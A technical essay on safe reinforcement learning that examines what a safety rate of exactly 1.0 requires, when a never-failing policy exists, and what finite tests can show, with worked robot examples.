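# Requiring a safety rate of 1.0 when finetuning policies with reinforcement learning

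## What does a safety rate of 1.0 require?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers use it to control robots, and AI companies use it to turn raw language models into assistants. Much of this work is finetuning, the further training of a system that can already do something useful. Finetuning on a task score usually improves performance on the task, but it does not by itself stop the system from causing damage along the way. The field of safe reinforcement learning studies how to prevent that damage. Most researchers in the field aim to make unsafe events rare. A stricter version of the problem requires that they never happen, so that the safety rate, the probability that a whole run contains no unsafe event, is exactly 1.0.

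### The setting

One example comes from *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which includes a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm at a table. In some of them, the arm has to carry a filled container among crowded tableware without spilling the contents.

The state is everything that matters about the scene at one moment, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the position of each glass. An action is a command to the motors. Each action leads to a new state that depends partly on chance, because objects slip and sensors make errors. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting scene to success or the time limit. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to states and actions, for instance one point when the container reaches its place. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training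 adjusts the network to increase the expected total reward of an episode. Finetuning starts this process from a base policy, perhaps one that learned to move objects by imitating human operators.

Nothing in that reward mentions the other glasses. The designer could subtract points for each breakage, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that safety is more than another reward term: a violation may be rare and still catastrophic, it may be unacceptable even during training, and a smooth numerical penalty may not capture it. The usual alternative is to keep a separate account. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost to the states, actions and rewards. The cost is a non-negative number that the system incurs when something unsafe happens, and it is zero otherwise. The problem is then to

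maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here r is the reward and c the cost at step t, E is the average over everything random in an episode, and d is the cost limit. The discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe this as one of the field's most popular formulations. They attribute its popularity to convenience, since cost has the same mathematical form as reward and the same methods handle both.

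### Four requirements that all go by the name of safety

| Requirement | Condition | Failures it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Low expected cost | Average total cost ≤ d | Any pattern of failures whose average cost stays within d |
| Bounded probability of failure | P(no unsafe event in an episode) ≥ 1 − δ | Failure in up to a share δ of episodes |
| Zero probability of failure | P(no unsafe event in an episode) = 1 | None, while the model's assumptions hold |
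| Safe action in every critical state | The most probable action is safe wherever an unsafe one exists | None from a safe start, if the policy always takes its most probable action |

A limit on expected cost does little to constrain the safety rate. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives 25 as a typical limit in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, a policy that spends 25 steps of every episode inside a hazard meets this limit with a safety rate of zero. A policy that avoids the hazard in 39 out of 40 episodes and spends 1,000 steps inside it in the remaining one also meets the limit, with a safety rate of 0.975. Discounting weakens the constraint further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total cost.

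Roboticists often want to limit the share of episodes that go wrong, for example by setting a maximum probability of hitting an obstacle during a flight. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) relate this kind of bound to a limit on expected cost. The probability that an episode has at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number at or below δ also keeps the failure probability at or below δ. However, a low failure probability doesn't guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps. A policy that goes wrong in one episode out of 200, and stays in the unsafe region for 100 steps when it does, has a failure probability of 0.005 but an expected count of 0.5. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless trained on a cumulative cost in their experiments, because a single pass-or-fail signal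 per episode tended to stall learning.

A safety rate of 1.0 requires a zero probability of failure. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the system staying out of a set of failure states at all times with probability 1. A condition that holds with probability 1 is said to hold "almost surely", but an almost-sure constraint doesn't always require zero cost. Wachi and colleagues list constraints under which the total cost almost surely stays below a positive threshold, and a policy can satisfy those while incurring some cost in every episode. "Zero constraint violation" is more misleading. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it means that a policy's constraint value stays under a threshold, which allows many unsafe events if the threshold is high enough. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation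 for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), "hard-constraint CMDP" does have the strict meaning of maximising reward while total cost remains zero.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, define safety by single decisions instead of whole episodes. They study a trained policy that must adapt to a new task while staying safe on the old one. They call an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one unsafe action is available there, and a policy is safe if its most probable action in every safety-critical state is safe. In Frozen Lake, one of their test environments, the safety-critical states are the squares from which a move can end in a hole in the ice.

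A policy that meets this definition and always takes its most probable action never steps from a safe state to an unsafe one, so an episode that starts safe stays safe. The definition is stricter than a safety rate of 1.0 because it also covers critical states that the policy never reaches. However, a policy that gives probability 0.6 to a safe step and 0.4 to a step into the hole still meets the definition, and it will fall in often if the deployed system draws actions at random from those probabilities. Oh and colleagues rule out such policies by requiring every action with positive probability to be safe.

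Looking one step ahead may also not be enough. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints now from states where the policy will keep satisfying them. For example, when a robot arm swings a full glass too fast, it may be too late for any command to prevent a spill, even though nothing has spilled yet. A policy with a safety rate of 1.0 must also avoid such states, and whether any policy can do so depends on the system's dynamics.

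### Why zero expected cost means zero failures

An average usually hides individual cases, but an average cost of zero rules out costs in individual episodes, provided that costs are never negative. The total cost of an episode is then a sum of non-negative terms, and a non-negative quantity has an average of zero only if it equals zero with probability 1. Every discount weight γᵗ is positive, so every cost in the sum must be zero too. Conversely, a policy that never incurs a cost has an expected cost of zero. Wagner and colleagues use this equivalence to solve a zero-failure problem with algorithms that only handle expected costs. Discounting also stops mattering, because a collision at step 500 breaks a limit of zero just as one at step 1 does.

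Wachi and colleagues assume in a footnote that costs are non-negative, and call this assumption important for their theory. It is easy to violate in practice, because many safety scores can be either negative or positive. A language model's safety score, for example, may be negative for a harmless answer and positive for a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts, where one response scores −10 and the other +5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, even though the second response is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation" and found it in their experiments. One model they started from had an average cost below the limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training it further under the average constraint did not make it safer, because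 it already satisfied that constraint.

Replacing each score C with max{C, 0} before averaging fixes this. Safe responses then count as zero and can no longer offset unsafe ones. In the example, the average becomes 2.5, which reveals the violation. Signed safety margins in robotics, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a minimum, have the same problem, and *ShieldVLA* (2026) converts its margin into a non-negative cost in the same way.

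The order of the two operations matters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a method for language models, averages the cost first, subtracts a threshold, and only then sets negative values to zero. With a threshold of zero, the responses scoring −10 and +5 would pass. This order is deliberate. The paper argues that enforcing safety on every response would need a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, and that optimising against the single worst violation is brittle. This argument seems to prove less than intended, because the average of the rectified costs is still an average, which a training algorithm can estimate from samples in the ordinary way, and Peng, Guo and colleagues prove that a penalty on it is equivalent to the per-response constraint. They concede, however, that finding a model that satisfies the constraint everywhere is "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)".

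### How small risks per step add up

When every step carries some chance of failure, longer episodes are more likely to include a failure. If a policy has a 0.001 chance of failing at each step, independent of earlier steps, it completes 1,000 steps without failing with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368. It fails in about 63% of episodes of that length. Reducing that to 1% requires a chance per step of about one in 100,000, and eliminating failures entirely requires a chance per step of zero.

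The calculation assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing at the next step, given survival so far, never changes. Ord used the same model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) to describe how success falls as tasks get longer. Later data fitted a declining hazard better, and Ord changed position. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cautions that even this decline may be an artefact of pooling different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 0.002 risk of failure per step. The average risk at the first step is again 0.001, but only about 43% of 1,000-step episodes fail. The pooled hazard appears to decline because the risky episodes tend to fail early, leaving a larger share of risk-free ones, even though no individual task gets safer as it goes on.

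So the 63% figure will not be accurate for every system. If we know only that each step has a 0.001 chance of being unsafe, the episode's failure probability could be anywhere from 0.001, if all the unsafe steps fall in the same episodes, to 1, if no episode has more than one. How the unsafe steps are distributed stops mattering only when the per-step risk is exactly zero.

### What a reported 1.0 refers to

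The safety rate is a property of the policy and its environment that nobody observes directly. A test gives a measured safety rate, which is the share of tested episodes with no recorded unsafe event. The true rate can be below 1.0 even when the measured rate is 1.0, and how far below it could plausibly be depends on the number of episodes tested.

A reported safety rate of 1.0 can be rounded up from a slightly lower value. For a simulated hopping robot with a speed limit, Wagner and colleagues report a safety probability of 1.0 for their method and, in the same table, a mean cost of 0.00028. Costs in that environment cannot be negative, so a positive mean implies at least one violation, which is lost when the safety probability is rounded. A measured rate also covers only the events the designers chose to record. If the cost function doesn't count scratches on the table, a policy can scratch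 the table in every episode and still score 1.0.

The requirement can cover only the finished policy or training as well. Wagner and colleagues focus on the finished policy and assume that training happens in simulation, where crashes do no harm. Oh and colleagues want no failures during training either. Wachi and colleagues classify the field's algorithms by this distinction. Methods that offer safety guarantees only after training has converged mostly constrain the total cost, while those that also offer them during training mostly constrain every step. For finetuning, the choice depends on where the new experience comes from. If a robot keeps learning in someone's kitchen, every intermediate policy needs to be safe.

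### The policy that does nothing

A robot arm that never moves has a safety rate of 1.0 in most table-top tasks, which makes safety scores hard to interpret. Peng, Wang and colleagues tested three off-the-shelf vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, without training them on the test tasks. The models completed between 0.0% and 1.8% of the tasks and scored 77.7% to 83.3% on safety. In between half and four-fifths of the episodes counted as safe, the arm never touched a relevant object. Among the episodes where it did touch one, 30% to 54% contained a violation.

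Whether doing nothing counts as safe depends on how the rule is worded. One ManiGuard rule requires the arm to close a jar before lifting it. An idle arm satisfies the benchmark's version of this rule because it never lifts the jar. A stronger version would also require the arm to close the jar eventually, so an idle arm would violate it. In other systems, doing nothing is itself dangerous. Mestres and colleagues require a walking humanoid to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground, and a humanoid with limp motors would quickly fall below that height.

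The standard remedy is to score task and safety together using the safe success rate, the share of episodes that complete the task without any unsafe event. An idle policy scores zero, as does one that always reaches the goal by breaking something. The safe success rate can be much lower than the plain success rate. Among the policies that Peng, Wang and colleagues finetuned on demonstrations, 6% to 21% of successful episodes violated the safety rules.

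For tasks with graded rewards, Wagner and colleagues define the safe reward as the average return over all episodes after setting the return of every unsafe episode to zero. This measure can hide important differences in safety. On a task where a simulated car drives in circles, their method and the older PPO-Lagrangian both reach a safe reward of 7.5, with measured safety rates of 0.99 and 0.86, respectively. The measure can also favor unsafe episodes when returns are negative, because replacing a negative return with zero raises the average. On one pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian has an average reward of −0.47 but a safe reward of −0.29. Papers should report the safety rate alongside both measures.

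### Is zero the right limit?

The argument for a limit of zero is that any positive limit permits some harm. If a cost stands for a collision with a person, a limit of 0.01 allows some such collisions. Wagner and colleagues hold that no meaningful "acceptable" amount exists for catastrophic failures. They also object that, in practice, engineers end up choosing the limit to make training work. To progress, learning needed a violation level of around 17 on their hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on a pushing task, and well below 1 on the easy ones. A limit chosen this way reflects how difficult the optimisation is and has little to do with how much harm anybody would accept. When they gave the older algorithms a limit of 15, the policies for the easier tasks became much less safe and earned hardly any more reward.

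Oh and colleagues point out that designers of safety-critical systems specify the conditions under which a certain class of failure should never occur. An average over episodes cannot provide that guarantee, because it allows for a rare catastrophe in any one of them.

The objection to requiring 1.0 is that real systems always carry some risk, and the rules for them allow for it. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", to mitigate those they cannot eliminate, and to leave a residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable". US aviation rules do not require zero risk either. The strictest probability category in the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), "extremely improbable", covers failures that nobody expects to see even once in the combined service lives of every airplane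 of one type. A stricter constraint also tends to reduce performance, as Wachi and colleagues note, and in some environments no policy can reach zero risk.

The reply is right about real systems, but it does little to justify the limits in common use. Suppose a type of robot will run ten million episodes over its life. To expect no failure in that time, its maker needs a failure probability well below one in ten million per episode. A limit of 25 units of cost, or even 0.01, is far looser than that. For training purposes, the aviation standard is much closer to zero than to the benchmark limits. A target of zero can also still work when no policy can reach zero. Wagner and colleagues prove that the idealised form of their algorithm, in a finite environment, converges to the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, even if that cost is not zero.

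The two sides are also talking about somewhat different things. A failure probability of zero applies to a model of the machine and its surroundings, and covers only specified events, starting states and disturbances up to a specified size. Regulators have to deal with the machine itself, whose sensors wear out and which may encounter conditions the engineers didn't plan for. Someone can require a failure probability of zero in the model and still have to estimate how often the model will be wrong. That estimate will be positive, and a person will have to judge whether it is acceptable.

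## When does a policy that never fails exist, and what must it give up?

Whether any policy can have a failure probability of zero depends on where episodes start and which events have a probability above zero in the model, but not on how likely those events are. For example, a car on a narrow road might be able to slow down by at most 8 metres per second every second. It would then need 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and about 39 metres from 25 metres per second. If an episode starts with the car 30 metres from a wall, the car can stop in time from the lower speed, but no policy can prevent a crash from the higher one.

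### The states from which perfect safety is possible

A set of states is controlled-invariant if every state in it offers at least one action that is certain to keep the system inside the set. Oh and colleagues work with the largest such set that contains no failure states, the maximal controlled-invariant safe set, written Ω*. For the car, it consists of every combination of speed v and distance x with v² ≤ 16x. In a state s of Ω*, the safe actions are those that cannot take the system out of the set:

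A_safe(s) = {a : every state that can follow s and a is in Ω*}.

At 20 metres per second and 25 metres from the wall, full braking is the only safe action. At 40 metres, the driver can still accelerate for a moment.

If the system has finitely many states, a process of elimination finds Ω*. It starts with all the states that are not failures, deletes every state in which every available action has some chance of leading to a failure or to a deleted state, and repeats the deletion step until a pass deletes nothing. The remaining states form Ω*. For continuous systems, exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Oh and colleagues put the limit for dynamic programming at six continuous state dimensions, whereas the simulated car in their experiments has at least 40 sensor readings.

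A policy that never fails from a given start exists exactly when that start is in Ω*. From inside Ω*, a policy only has to pick a safe action at every step. Oh and colleagues argue by contradiction that no such policy exists for starts outside Ω*. Suppose a policy never failed from a start outside Ω*, and collect all the states from which it never fails. From any of these states, the policy's next step must lead to another state in the collection, since otherwise the policy would have some chance of failing. The collection is therefore controlled-invariant, and adding it to Ω* gives a larger safe set, which is impossible because Ω* is the largest.

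If the starting state is random, every possible starting state must be in Ω*. If a glass is already falling in one starting scene out of 200, no policy can have a safety rate above 0.995. A time limit makes the requirement easier to meet, because a state is in Ω* only if a policy can stay safe from it forever. A car that is bound to hit a wall in ten seconds can still complete a five-second episode safely. The same elimination handles this case if the state includes the remaining time.

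*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) shows that one can identify which policies satisfy an almost-sure constraint without using the reward. An engineer who has worked out the safe actions for a robot in a given environment can therefore reuse them when the task changes, as long as the environment and the definition of failure stay the same.

### Disturbances without an upper limit

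A policy that never fails has to plan for the worst event that can happen. If the car's brakes sometimes slow it by only 6 metres per second each second, the policy must allow 33 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, instead of 25. If a wet road can halve the braking rate to 3, it must allow 67 metres. If the brakes can fail completely, the car is unsafe whenever it is moving towards the wall.

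Models of robots often include Gaussian noise, which has no largest possible value. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre shifts a robot at each step, and an obstacle is 10 centimetres away. The chance that a single step carries the robot into the obstacle is about 8 in 10²⁴. No fleet of robots would ever run long enough for this to happen. But the chance is positive in every state, so Ω* is empty and no policy in this model has a safety rate of exactly 1.0.

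In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) replace the yes-or-no question of feasibility with φ(s), the probability that an episode starting from s reaches an unsafe state. φ equals 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere it is the average of φ over the possible next states. The researchers note that in general stochastic environments even the best policy has some chance of failing from much of the state space, and they call a binary definition of feasibility "too conservative and impractical" there. Unlike Ω*, φ distinguishes a risk of 10⁻²⁴ from a risk of 0.1.

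Oh and colleagues keep the strict requirement but bound the disturbances. In their model, probabilities affect the average reward, while safety has to hold for every disturbance within the bound. A safety rate of 1.0 is possible again as long as disturbances stay within the bound.

### Why an ordinary neural network policy falls short of 1.0

Even if a never-failing policy exists, the network may be unable to represent it. For a choice among separate actions, most policies use a softmax. The network gives each action a score z, and the policy converts the scores into probabilities:

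π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every action has a nonzero probability. An action that scores 10 points below the best one has a probability of about 0.000045 or less. If an episode contains 100 opportunities to take that action, the chance of taking it at least once can reach 0.45%. For continuous commands such as motor torques, the usual policy draws from a Gaussian distribution, which also covers every value. Clipping the result to the motor's range leaves every command within that range possible.

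Oh and colleagues prove that a policy cannot be safe from a state in which it gives positive probability to an action outside A_safe. A policy that gives every action positive probability also reaches every state that some sequence of actions can reach. A single dangerous action in a single reachable state therefore puts the safety rate below 1.0. (With continuous commands, the dangerous ones have to fill some interval, because a Gaussian gives any one exact value a probability of zero.)

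More training makes a dangerous action less likely but never brings its probability to zero. The gradient on an action's softmax score is proportional to the action's probability, so the correction weakens as the action becomes rarer. With two actions and plain gradient ascent on the scores, the probability of the dangerous one eventually falls in inverse proportion to training time.

There are three common remedies.

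- **Masking** sets the score of every unsafe action to minus infinity before the softmax. Those actions then have a probability of exactly zero, and the others share the total. If three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the last one is unsafe, masking changes them to 0.667, 0.333 and 0. This requires a correct list of safe actions for every state the policy can reach. A mask that only checks whether the next state is a failure would let the driver accelerate past the point where braking still works.
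- **Truncated distributions** do the same for continuous commands. The policy cuts the Gaussian off at the edges of the safe range and rescales what is left. This is simple when the safe commands form a single interval, such as "brake at 5 or more". It is harder for an arm with seven joints among several obstacles, where the safe region can have an awkward shape.
- **Greedy deployment** switches off the randomness after training, so that the policy always takes its most probable action, or the mean of its Gaussian. No list of safe actions is needed to run it, but nothing ensures that the chosen action is safe. If an obstacle is straight ahead and the safe commands are to steer left or right, a Gaussian that covers both may have its mean in the middle. Greedy deployment also does nothing for safety during training, when the policy needs randomness to explore.

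Exploration can also conflict with masking, because some learning algorithms need a minimum probability for every action. In *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025) build on an algorithm that plays each of K actions with a probability of at least 1/T over T rounds. They found that none of the strategies this allows may be safe, so they loosened the safety limit by K/T. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this adds 0.001 to the limit, which hardly matters if the limit is 0.1 but means that a limit of zero is no longer zero.

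Removing unsafe actions doesn't lower the highest return a never-failing policy can achieve, because such a policy never takes them. That return can still be much lower than that of the best policy overall.

### A worked example with two routes

Suppose a robot can carry a container to its destination by two routes. The short route succeeds 95% of the time, fails harmlessly 4% of the time, and fails dangerously 1% of the time. The long route succeeds 80% of the time and never fails dangerously. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

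If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its success rate is 0.80 + 0.15p and its dangerous failure rate is 0.01p. A designer who allows a dangerous failure rate of d, up to 0.01, therefore lets it choose p = 100d, and the best success rate is

0.80 + 15d.

The best policy under a positive limit is usually a mixture of this kind. Genalti and colleagues describe how, in repeated choices generally, an optimal strategy may play the best action as often as the limit allows when that action breaks the limit. With d = 0.005, the robot takes the short route half the time, and all of the danger comes from those trips. With d = 0, it always takes the long route and succeeds 80% of the time.

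Suppose engineers make the short route much safer, so that it fails dangerously once in a million trips but still succeeds 95% of the time. The same calculation gives p = 1,000,000d and a best success rate of 0.80 + 150,000d, for d up to one in a million.

| Allowed rate of dangerous failure (d) | Best success rate if the short route fails 1 time in 100 | Best success rate if it fails 1 time in 1,000,000 |
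|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.8000015 | 0.815 |
| 0.000001 | 0.800015 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.815 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The top row is the same in both columns because, at a limit of exactly zero, the robot can't use the short route even when it is 10,000 times safer. The same improvement gains almost 15 percentage points when the limit is one in a million.

The reward lost to the constraint is the best reward of any policy minus the best reward of any policy that never fails. In this example, the loss is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 whether the probability of danger is one in a hundred or one in a million, and it drops to zero only if the danger disappears entirely. In general, the loss is zero whenever the best policy never fails, and it is undefined if the start lies outside Ω*, because then no never-failing policy exists.

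Whether it is worth always taking the long route depends heavily on how likely a dangerous failure is and how much harm it would do. Over a million trips, always taking the long route means 150,000 fewer successful deliveries. Compared with the original short route, it prevents 10,000 dangerous failures on average, or one for every 15 deliveries lost. Compared with the improved short route, it prevents only one on average. Many people would give up 150,000 deliveries to prevent a death, but hardly anyone would do so to prevent a broken plate.

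The safe success rate is 0.95 for the short route and 0.80 for the long one, so a designer who ranks policies by that measure alone will choose the short route, even though it sometimes fails dangerously.

The bound on disturbances also affects how much a policy must give up to never fail. If the one-in-a-million failure happens only during an unusually strong vibration, a designer can exclude such vibrations from the operating conditions. The short route then never fails in the model, and the amount given up falls from 0.15 to zero, even though the robot is exactly as dangerous as before. A reported amount therefore means little without a description of the events that the model leaves out.

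Training may also fail to find the best never-failing policy. Suppose it produces a policy that always takes the long route but completes the task only 72% of the time. The learning shortfall is the best reward of any never-failing policy minus the reward of the trained policy, here 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. The trained policy is 0.23 below the best unconstrained one, and the other 0.15 of that gap comes from requiring that the policy never fail. A robot that learned to stand still would earn no reward, so its shortfall would be 0.80.

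A better training algorithm can reduce the shortfall, which is the performance gap between the trained policy and the best safe policy, but it can't reduce the gap between the best safe policy and the best policy overall. Reducing that second gap requires changing the problem, for example by adding a lid to the container or a third route. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect safety filter need not reduce final performance, but they compare with the best safe policy, so their result concerns only the shortfall. The shortfall is meaningful only for a policy that never fails. A policy that takes the short route would have a shortfall of −0.15, which doesn't indicate good training.

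### Why learning without failures needs a safe start

So far, the designer has known which route is dangerous. A learning system usually has to learn this, and may have to do so without a single failure. Researchers often study this problem with bandits, which are repeated choices among fixed actions. They measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with always making the best safe choice. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but levels off at a fixed amount if regret grows linearly.

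A learner that knows nothing about its actions can't choose even the first one safely. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) concludes that learning without violations is impossible unless the learner starts with a set of actions guaranteed to be safe. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) likewise treats a known safe action as a precondition for having no violations in any round.

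Knowing one safe action may not be enough to learn anything useful. Suppose the robot knows that the long route is safe and knows nothing about the short one. It learns nothing about the short route by taking the long one, so it can never justify trying the short route. If the short route is actually safe, the robot gives up 0.15 successes per trip forever, or 1,500 over 10,000 trips.

In *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) study a class of problems that includes simple bandits. They prove that any algorithm that keeps expected cost within the limit in every round, with high probability, has linear regret in general, unless the learner knows a strategy whose cost is strictly below the limit. If the known strategy's cost is exactly at the limit, regret is still linear.

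A gap between the known action's expected cost and the limit lets the learner experiment. Say the limit on expected cost is 0.10, the known action costs 0.04, and an untested action could cost anything up to 1. The learner can try the untested action with probability 0.0625, about one round in 16, because the expected cost in the worst case is 0.04 × 0.9375 + 0.0625 = 0.10. The results show whether it can try the action more often without exceeding the limit. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) mixes whole policies in this way. A smaller gap makes learning slower. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) proves that the worst-case regret is at least of order 1/m², where m is the gap. Reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 raises 1/m² from 100 to 10,000.

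When the limit is zero and costs are non-negative, no policy can be strictly below the limit, and the share of rounds available for risky experiments is zero. This violates Slater's condition, which requires some policy to be strictly below the limit, so guarantees that depend on the condition apply only to positive limits.

A learner can still make progress if safe actions provide information about untested ones. For example, suppose a robot arm carries a glass whose liquid rises in proportion to the arm's acceleration, by an unknown factor. The rim is 3 centimetres above the liquid, and the engineers know that an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared is safe. At that acceleration the liquid rises by 1 centimetre, measured to within 0.1. The factor is therefore at most 1.1, so the arm can safely accelerate at up to about 2.7 metres per second squared. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm generalises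 this idea by taking only actions that are safe under every constraint function still consistent with the data. They also show that if safe actions provide too little information about better ones, no safe algorithm can make its average loss approach zero.

The arm could make progress because it had a measurement of how close it was to spilling and a rule that connected one acceleration to another. It would have learned much less from a record of only whether it spilled. The guarantees in this line of work also hold with high probability, not with probability 1. If the designer sets the confidence level at 99%, the learning run may have up to a 1% chance of including a violation.

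If failures during training are acceptable, the learner needs no prior knowledge. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a rule for bandits that keeps trying every action and permanently discards any that causes damage. The rule never discards a safe action, and it discards each dangerous action after exactly one failure. But an action that fails with probability μ takes 1/μ tries on average to fail, which is 100 trips for the original short route and a million for the improved one. Castellano and colleagues accept that a method without a model cannot avoid unsafe events in training. On a real robot, the failure that identifies a dangerous action may be the one the designers wanted to prevent.

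In intermediate cases, the guarantee depends on what the learner knows. Stradi and colleagues show that if some policy stays strictly below the limit but the learner doesn't know it, the total violation can stay under a constant, however long learning lasts. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adds that a learner who knows such a policy but not its exact costs can still avoid violations by estimating them cautiously.

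Stradi and colleagues point out that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint, and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* suggests a cautious rule-based controller for self-driving cars. An engineer can check policies this simple by reasoning about them. In finetuning, the obvious candidate for a safe policy is the base policy, but it is usually a large neural network that nobody can check this way. The evidence that it is safe therefore comes mostly from test episodes.

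## What can a finite number of tests show?

A finite number of tests without a failure can rule out high failure rates but not very low ones. Suppose engineers run a base policy for 1,000 episodes and record no failures. If its true failure probability were 0.01 per episode, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 0.00004, so they can safely dismiss that value. If the true probability were 0.0001, they would see no failures about 90% of the time, so the result gives them almost no reason to doubt that value.

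### The bound after a clean test

A policy that fails each episode with probability ε, independently of the others, completes N episodes without a failure with probability (1 − ε)^N. The engineers choose a small number β, often 0.05, as the chance of being misled that they will tolerate. They then reject every failure rate that would have produced a clean test less often than that. Setting (1 − ε)^N equal to β and solving for ε gives the highest rate that survives:

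ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, use this result to test a base policy before finetuning. They take it from the scenario approach, a body of theory for deriving guarantees from random samples. With β = 0.05, the bound is close to 3/N, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 episodes without a violation, the bound is 0.3%.

The 95% confidence means that the test procedure will pass a policy whose failure rate is above the bound at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular policy's failure rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

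If the test does contain failures, the Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation. For k failures in N episodes, the upper bound is the ε that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. One failure in 1,000 episodes raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%, and five failures raise it to about 1.05%.

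| Failure probability to rule out | Episodes needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below one in ten million would take 30 million episodes without a failure. For a type of robot that will run ten million episodes over its life, that is three times its service life. Tests of language models are usually much smaller. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight sets of test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. A model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 12% chance of giving none in a test of that size. If the rate were one in 100,000, the chance would be 98%.

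In *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings the buyer can't inspect, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) reject the usual textbook confidence interval because it is unreliable when the failure rate is near zero. That interval adds to the observed failure rate p a margin proportional to √(p(1 − p)/N). When p is zero, the margin is also zero, so a single episode without a failure would give an upper bound of zero on the failure rate.

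### Why the bound never reaches zero

For any finite N, the upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − β^(1/N), is positive. A better formula would not change this, because whatever N the engineers choose, a policy with a failure probability of 0.01/N passes all N episodes about 99% of the time. Any rule that declares the failure rate to be zero after N clean episodes would be wrong about that policy about 99% of the time.

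A single genuine failure proves that the failure rate is above zero, so the safety rate is below 1.0. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that without a failure, the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate stays at zero. N tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a safety rate of exactly 1.0 and with every rate down to about 1 − 3/N.

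This is a problem for algorithms that release a policy only after it passes a statistical test. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) calls such algorithms Seldonian. The user specifies a constraint and the maximum probability with which the algorithm may return a solution that violates it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its algorithm splits the prompts into two sets, trains a candidate on the first, and uses the second to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm releases the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model.

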